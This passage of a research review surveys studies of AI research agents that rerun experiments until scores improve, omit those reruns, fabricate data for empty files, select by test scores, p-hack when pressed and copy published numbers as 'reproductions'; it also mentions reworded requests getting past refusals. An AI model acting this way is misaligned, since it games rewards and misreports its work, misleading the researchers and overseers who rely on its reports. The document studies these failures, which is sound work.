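Owen and Bye say the reruns were probably reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for unintended solutions that earn a model a high reward. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The transcripts show that both models recognised that reruns would inflate their scores, so the models were probably not confused about the effect, but they may have misunderstood whether the rules allowed reruns. Incoherence is also possible, because a model can recognise a problem while planning an experiment and then fail to account for it when writing the report many hours later.

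A habit from training could produce the same behaviour without any plan to deceive. The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes reflexes that training has rewarded from flexibly pursuing reward. A model with the reflex would keep rerunning even when it gained nothing, while a model pursuing reward would stop. Epoch's test can't distinguish the two, because a higher score was always the goal.

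The evidence on reruns comes from one task and two write-ups. Both agents reran experiments until the score improved, but if each model is treated as a random draw from similar agents, two out of two is compatible with a true rate as low as about 16%. There is some evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol cuts corners elsewhere. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the model sometimes cheats, according to the system card its developer published with it. But cheating on coding tasks need not involve reruns or a misleading report.

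The 15% is also a poor estimate of how agents compare with people. Epoch compared the agents with a published human method that had already succeeded, but other researchers may have spent as much computing time on ideas that failed and never published them. The human gain also depends on the task, so an agent's share of it could change considerably with a different choice of tasks. After five hours of training, SDPO scored from about 3 points below the main version of GRPO on some tasks to 23 points above it for one model on chemistry questions.

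These limits matter less for the finding about disclosure. However good SDPO is, Sol reran its experiments and did not tell the reader.

### Whether a score-only task invites reruns

The agents could give up, but a null result would not have raised their scores, while rerunning experiments could. The task may also have encouraged them not to disclose the reruns, since a grader who learned of them would discount the gain, as Epoch did. Because the task required something new, the agents also had a reason not to mention SDPO or other earlier work. Human researchers face similar pressure when publication in a journal or at a conference depends on having a new method that beats the baseline.

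*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested whether models could cut the time needed to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU. Fable 5 made a real improvement but also exploited gaps in the rules, sometimes knowingly and sometimes not. The researchers reran the solutions 200 times and regraded them, which removes most of the reward for lucky runs.

Pressure to improve a score can also lead an agent to use better statistics. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a task in which they had to keep improving a score without internet access. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise. In 42, it found that results varied even with the same random seed, and several models used this to compare methods more reliably. So a score-only task does not always lead agents to treat noise as progress. However, this result concerns how the agents ran experiments,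 and an agent that measures noise carefully could still leave it out of a report.

Changing an agent's instructions can change this behaviour. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week course project in which OpenAI's older model o3 was asked to optimise a training program. An LLM judge found reward hacking in all ten runs. Clarifying the instructions did not help, but adding a "more situational instruction" reduced it to three runs in ten. If the added instruction had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The test covered only one model and one task, and the judge may have made mistakes.

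*Into the Unknown* also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Many of its problems had no single score to maximise, and its judge seldom found selective reporting. This fits the idea that score-only tasks make selective reporting more common, but *Into the Unknown* also prohibited it, and the two tests differ in subject and in how the researchers looked for omitted runs.

A direct test would give the same agents the same problem under three sets of rules. Graders would score the first group only on its best reported result. For the second, they would retrain the submitted method with new random seeds and use the average score. They would give the third full credit for a well-supported null result. If grading on the best score causes agents to rerun experiments until the score improves, the first group should do this most often and disclose it least. The test would take a lot of compute on Epoch's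 task, which needs 3,000 GPU-hours per attempt, but the image classifier needs little enough to be trained hundreds of times.

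## Agents that reported their negative results

GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up in InnovationEval, but on another task it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. That task comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers and researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. A much larger study, with 936 agents in 35 laboratories, followed in November 2026. In both studies, agents gave up attractive claims when their data went against them, but some also made the opposite mistake of treating a weak null result as proof that there is nothing to find.

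### Two questions and six days

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the human researchers without seeing their paper. The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Neither was public at the time, so the agents could not have memorised the findings or looked them up.

One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled as directions in the space of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other was how to build an alarm for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows in a single pass. Their accuracy can fall without warning when the new rows differ from the examples. The alarm had to fire when accuracy fell, stay silent when the change was harmless, and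 use something specific to this kind of model.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It had $3,000 for model calls, rented GPUs, web access and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. It could hand parts of the work to subagents, which are separate sessions of the model that report back to the lead agent. One subagent reviewed drafts from the PDF alone, and the agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

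The human experts rejected both papers, giving the one on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on TabPFN 1 out of 6. They criticised the dense writing and the choice of data and experiments. But the grades do not measure how accurately the papers described their experiments.

### What the logs showed

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw model calls and all their committed code. They found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. They were surprised to find that the agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results.

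The persona agent, which worked on personality traits, had planned to report that trained traits carry over to behaviour outside the training. An early test showed no transfer, and the agent dropped the claim. After an AI reviewer rejected a draft, the agent ran stronger experiments. It also compared its method with a rival method using the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's new headline claim. The agent conceded in the finished paper that its method was no better than the rival. During the extra day, it spent nine hours testing another method, which failed, and logged that result too.

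The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and committed to writing a paper about the negative result. Later, a replication on a second tabular model seemed to reverse that finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. This is weaker evidence of honesty than the persona agent's behaviour, because the negative finding was by then the paper's main claim, and a biased researcher would also have checked a result that seemed to contradict it.

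Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times. The researchers had told the lead agent to double-check the subagents' work, and it caught the problem each time, so none of these results reached a final draft. The count does not include any errors that both the lead agent and the people reading the logs missed.

Before the runs, the researchers asked collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy what they expected to find in the logs. Seven of eleven expected an agent to fish for significant results or report selectively, and four expected one to misreport or lie about an experiment. Most of the collaborators were too pessimistic about selective reporting.

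Alfaqeeh and colleagues nevertheless list the shadow evaluations and InnovationEval as case studies that point to selective reporting. As evidence, they cite competent engineering, little scientific progress and two rejections. These details are accurate, but they concern the quality of the research. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents did report their negative results.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the persona paper, suspected a milder kind of selection. He wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The five main traits looked hand-picked, and the results did not extend to a set of ten. But he knew about the ten-trait result because the agent had included that test in the paper.

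Three runs, including the one by GPT-5.6 Sol, are too few to estimate how often agents misreport. Even if they were a random sample and the researchers missed nothing, the true share of runs with misreporting could be as high as 71%. Outsiders can check the logs for the persona question but not for TabPFN, because that paper was still unpublished. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, the log analysis took over a hundred hours. The essay also acknowledges that its writers are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon automate AI research. They are sceptical, so they had little reason to overlook cheating, which would have given them another failure to report.

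### Overclaimed null results

The TabPFN agent made two negative claims, and only one was sound. The sound claim was that no alarm can detect a change in how labels depend on the inputs if the inputs look the same as before. This follows from the task, because the alarm receives new rows without their labels and so gets the same kind of data whether or not the relationship has changed.

The agent also claimed that signals from inside the model offer no advantage over methods that work with any model. It based this on a few signals it had designed itself and tested mostly on artificial changes to the data. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called the step from the failure of these signals to a general rule "a huge leap" and a kind of "proof by example". He knew from his own research that these particular signals do not work, so the agent's narrower result was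 probably right.

A few failures establish little. Suppose one in ten signals of this kind would work, and each test detects a working signal 80% of the time. Six signals picked at random would then all fail with probability (1 − 0.1 × 0.8)⁶, or 61%. Even if the tests never missed a working signal, six failures out of six would be compatible with up to 46% of such signals working. The agent did not pick at random, and its failures count for more if it tried the most promising ideas first, but they still cannot support a claim about every possible signal.

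The persona agent's null result had a different weakness. The agent trained models on the style of misaligned answers and found that they did not misbehave more broadly. Africa thought the finding was potentially interesting, but suspected that the small, hand-written training sets explained much of the failure to produce bad behaviour, which is hard to produce anyway. The agent could have run a positive control by training a model on openly harmful answers, using equally small training sets. If that model had misbehaved, readers would know that the test could detect the effect.

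*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that "no significant difference" is not evidence that two things are equal. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers first decide the smallest effect that would matter and then show that the confidence interval excludes effects that large.

A careful list of limitations did not prevent the overclaim. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's honesty and thought it overstated some limitations, but he gave it the lowest mark for quality. Africa described the persona paper as "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done". Much of the hedging came from the review process. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents responded to basic criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The TabPFN agent's AI reviewer objected in its final review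 that six hand-designed statistics could not rule out an advantage. But the AI reviews mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

The TabPFN paper's positive claim was also weaker than it looked. The agent's own test beat two published detectors on artificial data, but the agent had written its own version of one of them instead of using its public code. The test's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real data, where guessing would score 0.5, and the agent did not compare it with the published detectors on that data.

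Some collaborators argued that settling on a negative result too early resembled reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed, because they defined reward hacking as deceiving a reviewer into giving a high score to a paper with a marketable but unsupported result. Under that definition, a paper that overstates a null result and earns a low score is not reward hacking. Overstating the result can still help the agent, because a claim that no such signal exists sounds more like a contribution than a report that six ideas failed.

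### 936 agents in 35 laboratories

Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors published the larger study as the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*. Torres (2026) summarises it briefly in *No. 036*, and Maier (2026) describes it in more detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. The study began with one laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35. People chose the topics and supplied hardware and money, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. Over twelve weeks the agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models, produced 936 studies. Most of these trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

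According to Maier, about a third of the first laboratory's agents (20 of 62) openly corrected their own claims before publishing the study. They made 32 corrections, many within hours of posting the claim. This is good evidence that agents will correct themselves in public, although the count does not include false claims that nobody noticed.

Negative results were common, with only 22.6% of the studies reporting support for their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. The low rate of support may partly reflect the kind of work the agents did. In continual learning, which studies how models can learn new things without forgetting old ones, most agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and did not propose a solution. Only 11% of 125 agent studies in this field offered a fix that beat the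 strongest baseline, compared with 76% of 166 human papers. But major conferences had accepted all the human papers, while the agents' archive included their failures, so publication bias would produce some of that gap even if both groups had equally good ideas.

The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. Such a ledger guards directly against fabricated and misattributed numbers, because an auditor can open the linked file instead of searching thousands of values for a match. In *Into the Unknown*, that kind of search also found matches for most of the deliberately altered numbers. But the ledger does not reveal runs that the agent left out of the paper, or show whether the experiment tested what the agent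 thought it tested.

A journal that one laboratory founded in the final week shows why the second problem matters. Its agent editor read the code of three submissions and found that none of it matched the claims. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor's warning prompted another agent to check its own submission, and in less than two minutes it found that benchmark answers had leaked in and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, a result that was not significant, so the paper would have reported a false positive.

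A guest editor turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. The scripts overturned the headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. These rates do not apply to the whole archive, because referees had already questioned the conclusions tested. They do show that a paper's conclusion can be wrong even when its numbers are correct.

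The most common error in interpreting null results was to treat a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed, as the TabPFN agent had done. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% made this error. In another case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement, and so reported failed runs as a finding. An archive of negative results may therefore still mislead readers about which ideas do not work.

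*Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans, but Maier's account suggests more caution. Two Gemini models compared 202 agent studies with matched human preprints and rated the agents' claims as better supported, by 2.08 points on a ten-point scale. However, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replications, and papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The count of public self-corrections also comes from the first laboratory. Much of the best evidence therefore describes one well-organised group and may not apply to agents in general. The ratings are also uncertain because the Gemini models judged only the text, and in a separate check, all 21 hosted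 text-only judge set-ups failed a simple test with scrambled words.

### What differed between the settings

| Study | What the agents had to produce | Who checked the work | What the agents reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval | A training method that beat a baseline score | Human researchers, afterwards | Gains inflated by reruns, with little or no disclosure |
| Gunsilius and colleagues, simulated data | One "compelling, defensible finding" | Human researchers, afterwards | Significant effects in 54% to 98% of datasets that had none |
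| Kirgis and colleagues | A paper fit for a leading conference | The lead agent, AI reviewers and, afterwards, human experts | Negative results, including one overclaimed null |
| *A Society of AI Scientists* | Studies on topics set by people | Other agents, with access to code and data | Mostly unsupported hypotheses, with many overclaimed nulls |

These settings differ in many ways, so the table cannot show which difference mattered. The model alone does not explain the contrast, because GPT-5.6 Sol was used in both InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations. But it ran in different software with different instructions, and it wrote up only one project in each study.

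Models behave differently under the same instructions. Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents for the most statistically compelling result in the data from a well-known minimum-wage study. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* gave three agents the same short guidelines. Codex wrote empirical studies 87% of the time, and its titles often contained words like "negative", "controlled" and "pilot". Kimi Code presented 79% of its papers as new methods. A null result is easier to publish in a study that tests whether something works than in a paper that announces a new method.

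The goal they were given could plausibly explain why the agents in the shadow evaluations reported negative results, since they had no single score that a lucky rerun could raise. But removing the score is not enough to prevent selection, because the agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested had no score either and still found effects in data that contained none. The word "compelling" may have encouraged this, but the shadow evaluations also asked for an impressive result worthy of a top conference. The difficulty of selection may also matter, since an agent can try another statistical analysis in seconds, while a training method that does not work is harder to rescue.

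Gunsilius and colleagues also found a form of selection that is easy to miss in a transcript. In an analysis of data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. They found this by rerunning the agent on many parts of the data. Kirgis and colleagues ran each shadow evaluation too few times to detect such a tendency, so their agents may have been selective without leaving any unreported experiments in the logs.

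The rules about stopping may also have affected the outcome. An agent could give up in InnovationEval, but the shadow evaluations required a paper. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this requirement may have led the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result. The agent still deserves credit, because it could have written a false positive paper instead. But the requirement may also have encouraged the overclaim, because an impossibility result makes a more substantial paper than a few failed ideas. Letting the agent submit a short report of failed attempts would test this.

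Reviewers could push agents toward disclosing null results or toward fabricating data. The AI reviewers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* gave papers credit for being honest about negative results, which the study's human researchers thought human reviewers would not do. An agent that revises its paper to satisfy such reviewers has a reason to disclose a null result. But the writing agent in the Jr. AI Scientist made up ablation studies when an AI reviewer asked for more. The agents in the shadow evaluations responded to reviews by running real experiments, which they had the money and tools to do. They also used a newer model, so it is unclear whether their resources or the model made the difference.

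The instruction to double-check subagents is another untested explanation. It gave the lead agent a reason to look for false results, but Kirgis and colleagues did not run the same project without it. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, built a stronger check into a research system by having a reviewer from a different model family rerun each study from its records before the agent revises the paper. Each of the five runs produced a paper whose results others could recompute, and Fujimura reported every run. Running the same projects with and without the reviewer would show how much the check contributes.

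In the 936-agent study, negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, which may have removed a reason to hide them. But the agents worked with open code, a ledger and colleagues who could rerun their experiments, which may also have discouraged hiding. The number of laboratories grew from one to 35 during the study, so a change in how often agents cited negative results could have causes other than the credit rule.

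## Controlled experiments on what agents select and claim

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one condition, keep the others the same and compare what the agent does. This can show what causes an agent to select a result or overstate a claim, which comparisons between different studies cannot. But the researchers also design the situations, so the rates they find depend on how tempting or difficult those situations are.

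### Test scores that conflicted with the other evidence

Luo and colleagues tested whether Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2 choose among experiments based on test scores. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, that the underlying models could not have seen in training. Both systems ran on their default models, except that the AI Scientist-v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code because its usual coding model had been withdrawn.

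The researchers ran 20 projects and took five candidates from the logs of each project, each with its plan, code and results. In the control condition, the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. In the other condition, the researchers reversed the test scores and changed nothing else, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. Each system then chose a candidate ten times per project in each condition.

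| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist-v2, control | AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

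The AI Scientist chose the candidate with the best test score and the worst training and validation scores about half the time. Its choices changed between the two conditions, whereas a system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates about equally often in both. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, perhaps because it scores candidates one at a time, while the AI Scientist compares all five together.

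The 200 trials per condition came from only 20 projects, so they are not independent. If each project counted only once, the AI Scientist's change would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but Agent Laboratory's would be borderline.

This kind of selection biases a paper before any writing begins, because the chosen candidate's test score will be too high on average even if the writing model copies it exactly. For example, a system might have five equally good candidates whose scores differ only through independent noise. If it chose by test score half the time and by validation score otherwise, it would overstate the result by 0.58 standard deviations on average.

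The experiment does not measure how exaggerated the results in real papers are. Validation and test scores usually agree, so a system that looks at both will often choose the same candidate as one that looks only at validation scores. The reversed scores were also strange enough to suggest a bug, so a careful researcher might distrust a candidate that did well in validation and badly on the test data.

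### Choices of data, metrics and benchmarks

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a sound method should not have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data, but the AI Scientist reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. In those runs, it had cut down or replaced the supplied data, and its papers did not always disclose this.

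The researchers found no evidence that either system reported whichever metric looked better. They defined two equally valid accuracy scores, one weighted towards sequences with many different shapes and the other towards sequences with many colours. They could lower either score by flipping labels on the sequences that counted most towards it. When the instructions listed the shape score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. When the colour score came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs.

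The order of the instructions therefore explains most of Agent Laboratory's choices. Leaving out a valid score because of that order is omission, not selective reporting. The AI Scientist reported both scores in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, where it used other measures.

The AI Scientist chose the easiest benchmarks more often when it could see earlier results. It could choose from 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, but it was not told the levels. When the researchers showed it the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18% when they hid those scores. Easy datasets give high accuracy, though not necessarily a larger gain over earlier methods. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whether or not it saw the scores.

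### Right-looking results with wrong explanations

An agent can report its numbers correctly and still explain them wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied this problem in 28 episodes, each a complete run by one agent. Claude Opus 4.6 did 20 of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did four each. The agents had to use a simulation of a light detector buried in ice to find out whether photon arrival times can distinguish muons from electrons.

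A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so only a short stretch of its track sends light directly to the detector. That light arrives almost all at once, followed by a few late photons. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. A good way to tell the two apart is the share of photons that arrive within one nanosecond of the first, called the early fraction, which is higher for muons. The standard deviation of arrival times is less reliable. It is about equal for both particles at 10 metres from the detector and larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres.

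Eulig gave the agents one of four prompts and counted the episodes in which an agent got a result that looked right but defended it with an explanation its own data contradicted or a general claim that went beyond its data.

| What the prompt contained | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The research question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| The question and five required steps, including a section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
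| The definition of the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Both measures and a partly false account of the physics | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The Claude episode in the last row, number 19, began with good reporting. The prompt stated that electrons should produce more early light because their showers are compact. The agent calculated the early fraction at three distances and found the opposite. The early fraction was 0.365 for muons and 0.170 for electrons at 10 metres, 0.365 and 0.200 at 20 metres, and 0.363 and 0.338 at 25 metres. The agent rejected the false claim, as did the other four Claude agents given this prompt.

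The agent then had to name the single best measure and explain why it worked. It chose the spread of arrival times and wrote that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own table gave spreads at 10 metres of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons, nearly equal at the distance where the geometric explanation predicts the largest difference. It also dismissed the early fraction, claiming its direction was unreliable, although the fraction was higher for muons at all three distances.

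The result looked right because the spread did separate the particles at 20 and 25 metres, but the cause was a small number of late photons. Using data from many episodes, Eulig removed the latest 5% of photons from each event, and the average spread for muons at 10 metres fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds. Someone who trusted the agent's explanation would expect the method to work best close to the detector, where it fails.

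The prompt may have contributed to the mistake. It also stated that muons should have the larger spread, which is partly true, and the agent chose the measure that matched this remaining claim. The agent's doubts about the early fraction were partly reasonable, because only about four photons arrived per event at 25 metres and the difference between 0.363 and 0.338 could easily be chance. The agent could have called the evidence at that distance inconclusive without claiming that the direction changed.

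The other cases vary in how directly the data contradicted the agent's claim. The three Claude agents that received only the research question measured the share of photons in the first 20% to 25% of each event's duration. This share was higher for electrons at 10 metres, so the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light. But electron events contain many more photons, and a rare late photon often stretches the duration so that most of the others fall in the first quarter. None of the three agents had calculated the fraction of photons within one nanosecond, which was higher for muons on the same events and would have exposed the error. The agent in episode 19, by contrast, contradicted numbers it had already reported.

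Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the partly false account, reported the contrary result that electrons had the larger spread at 25 metres. It attributed this to scattering and still called the spread a "robust indicator". A reader could see the conflict only by comparing the conclusion with the table.

Claude made no such errors when it had to follow the five steps, but this does not show that the steps helped. With five episodes per prompt, the difference between three errors and none could be chance, and both Gemini models made the error under the same prompt. Four of the five Claude agents also abandoned timing and used the number of photons or a statistical classifier instead. They did not explain these measures, so the measures could not count as wrong under Eulig's rules.

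Eulig classified the episodes alone, after the fact, and presents them as proof that the error occurs, not as an estimate of how often it does. The prompt with only the research question is close to ordinary simulation research, and the false claim resembles a mistaken assumption in a supervisor's brief. However, each agent could run at most six simulations of 50 particles, so it could not collect more data when the evidence was weak.

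### Tasks with missing data or impossible conditions

In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) built 33 tasks designed so that an agent could finish them only by misrepresenting something. In one, the agent had to analyse sensor readings from a file that contained column names but no data. They gave every task to seven models (231 runs in total) and compared each report with the agent's actions.

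Clear misconduct occurred in 36 runs (16%). The headline figure of 34% also includes runs with poor methods but no misconduct. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had one case of misconduct, GPT 5.2 two, DeepSeek V3.2 three, Gemini 3.1 Pro five, Qwen3.5 six, GLM 5 Pro seven and Kimi 2.5 Pro 12.

No problems appeared in the 21 runs designed to tempt agents into reporting only favourable metrics, or in the 21 that tested whether they would tune a method on test data. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' results on metrics and data leakage. However, the metrics runs covered only three tasks, and even 21 independent runs with no cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The tasks also did not involve long projects with many failed attempts, where agents have more results to choose from.

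Misconduct was most common when the agent lacked data or could not meet a condition of the task, with seven cases out of 21 for each. Claude's only case involved the empty file of sensor readings. It reported loading 2,400 rows, named four machines that did not exist, gave their vibration and temperature, and drew up a maintenance schedule, when it should have reported that the run had failed.

Kimi's data on flame speed contained a sudden jump that contradicted the expected physics. The agent separated the jump from the rest of the data, fitted a curve to what remained, and presented the jump as evidence of two kinds of combustion without considering a measurement error.

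The instructions strongly encouraged such behaviour by forbidding the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure before it had written a report. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of these rules on the three tasks with missing data, running each model three times per task with the rules and three times without them.

| Outcome | With the rules | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the task with made-up data | 36 of 63 runs | 35 of 63 runs |
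| Agent did not disclose that the data were made up | 13 of 63 runs | 2 of 63 runs |

Without the rules, agents made up data about as often but disclosed it much more often. This difference matters because readers can discount a report that admits its data are invented. The evidence for it is weaker than 63 runs per condition would normally provide, because models nearly always made the same decision about inventing data when they repeated a task. If they were just as consistent about disclosure, the comparison is closer to four cases against one among 21 combinations of model and task, a difference that could be due to chance.

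These counts also do not support the paper's broader statement that every model generated synthetic data when given an empty dataset. With the rules in force, agents made up data to complete the task in 57% of runs.

Researchers do encounter empty files and missing passwords, but they are seldom forbidden to report them. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues also required a paper, but the agents were allowed to report that their approaches had failed, and did. The 16% is therefore best read as a rate under unusually strong pressure. The classification is also somewhat subjective, because the researchers labelled the runs themselves and did not measure how well they agreed.

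### Pressing agents for a significant result

P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would do it on request. They ran 640 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex analysed data from four published papers with null results, an average of 80 for each combination of model and paper. According to the description of a p-hacking tool on PyPI, the public index of Python software, both agents refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct. But *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* notes that a reworded request could get past these refusals.

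The reworded requests are probably closer to what agents receive at work. *Learnings and Pitfalls* gives examples from staff who were testing changes to a product. One asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. Another had found that a result became significant when a certain date was excluded, and asked for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". Sometimes there is a valid reason, such as a recording system failure that day, so an agent cannot simply refuse all such requests.

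An agent that agrees to search has many analyses to choose from. The PyPI tool's example uses data with no treatment effect, which can be analysed in 25,920 defensible ways. The lowest p-value from 1,000 analyses was 0.001. When the tool's developer repeated the search on 200 other datasets with no effect, 64% of them produced a result at least that significant.

Pressure can also change an agent's conclusion without changing its estimates much. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave agents survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT 5.5) each did 20 runs with a neutral prompt and another 20 with a prompt that told them to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the result closest to the hypothesis.

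Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in two runs under the neutral prompt and 18 under the confirmatory prompt. The share of its estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent did not need many new results to change its conclusions, because a typical run under the neutral prompt already contained about ten supportive estimates among about 53 models. For Codex, the number of supportive runs rose only from three to five.

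This is good evidence that Claude Code follows an instruction to select, but not that it would select without one. In a separate condition, the researchers said only that they believed in the hypothesis. Supportive conclusions rose from two to five out of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but neither change was significant.

In one pair of Claude Code runs, the agent's plan made it easier to claim support in the run with the stated belief than in the neutral run. In the neutral run, the agent planned to claim support only if four of six main models were individually significant and three of ten further checks agreed. In the run with the stated belief, it required one significant combined result and four main estimates in the right direction. It then declared support with a p-value of exactly 0.050, which would not have met the stricter rule. A single pair of runs cannot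 show that the belief caused the change, because an agent may write different rules each time.

Some of the same researchers tested whether agents would claim to reproduce a result when they could not. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), they gave Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) the materials from published studies. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct answer was to say so. The agents did each task three times in each of three conditions.

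| What the agent received | Claude Code, correct on impossible tasks | Codex, correct on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The available data and code | 100% | 100% |
| The same materials and the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| The same materials, the paper and an instruction to match its results | 70% | 60% |

When the agents gave wrong answers, they often took numbers from the paper and presented them as if they had reproduced them. The researchers attribute Claude Code's fall from 100% to 70% correct to the confirmatory instruction, but in that condition the agent also had the paper. With the paper alone, Claude Code scored 63%, so there is no evidence that the instruction made it worse. Codex did do worse when the instruction was added, falling from 27 to 18 correct answers in 30 attempts.

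People who ask an agent to check a published result will usually give it the paper, so the condition with access to the paper is closer to ordinary use. Ten tasks are too few to estimate a precise error rate, but Claude Code made mistakes without anyone asking it for a particular result.

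## Deliberate spin, imitation or failure to notice

Suppose an agent calls a training penalty promising even though the average gain was only 0.1 points. It may have registered that the result was weak but presented it as strong because strong results are rewarded more. It may have copied the tone of published papers, which usually report something promising. Or it may have looked only at the largest gain and never registered that the average was close to zero.

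Deliberate spin, in this sense, requires that the agent has registered the result's weakness and that its report would change if the rewards changed. Researchers can test both conditions. Deliberate spin doesn't require consciousness or a human-like wish to deceive.

### What each explanation predicts

| What researchers change | Deliberate spin | Imitation of papers | Failure to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
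| Null results earn full credit | Less spin | Little change | No change |
| The reader will check the logs | Less spin | Little change | No change, unless the warning makes the agent recheck |
| The agent writes a lab log instead of a paper | Little change if the rewards stay the same | Less spin | No change |
| A fresh copy of the model, with nothing to gain, reads the same logs | It reports the null result | It reports the null result in a plain answer but spins it in a paper | It misses the null result too, unless the mistake came from judging its own work |
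| Someone asks the agent privately what it found | It reports the null result if admitting it costs nothing | It reports the null result | It repeats the false claim |

No single experimental change can separate all three explanations. Asking the agent privately can show that it knew the result was null, but not why it wrote something else. Changing the rewards and the format separately would help explain why. If agents spun null results in papers but not in lab logs, whatever the rewards, imitation would be the better explanation. The instructions about rewards need careful wording, because telling an agent that null results earn credit also tells it what kind of paper to write, and an agent that was only imitating papers could change its report in response.

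### Changing the incentive

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, tested how incentives affect agents' reports in professional tasks such as claim assessments and clinical trials. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks with the same facts, files and tools. One version of each pair had only routine requirements, while the other added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to go unchecked or a conflict between goals. The agents received the relevant facts, including explicit error messages when a tool failed, so ignorance probably doesn't explain most false reports.

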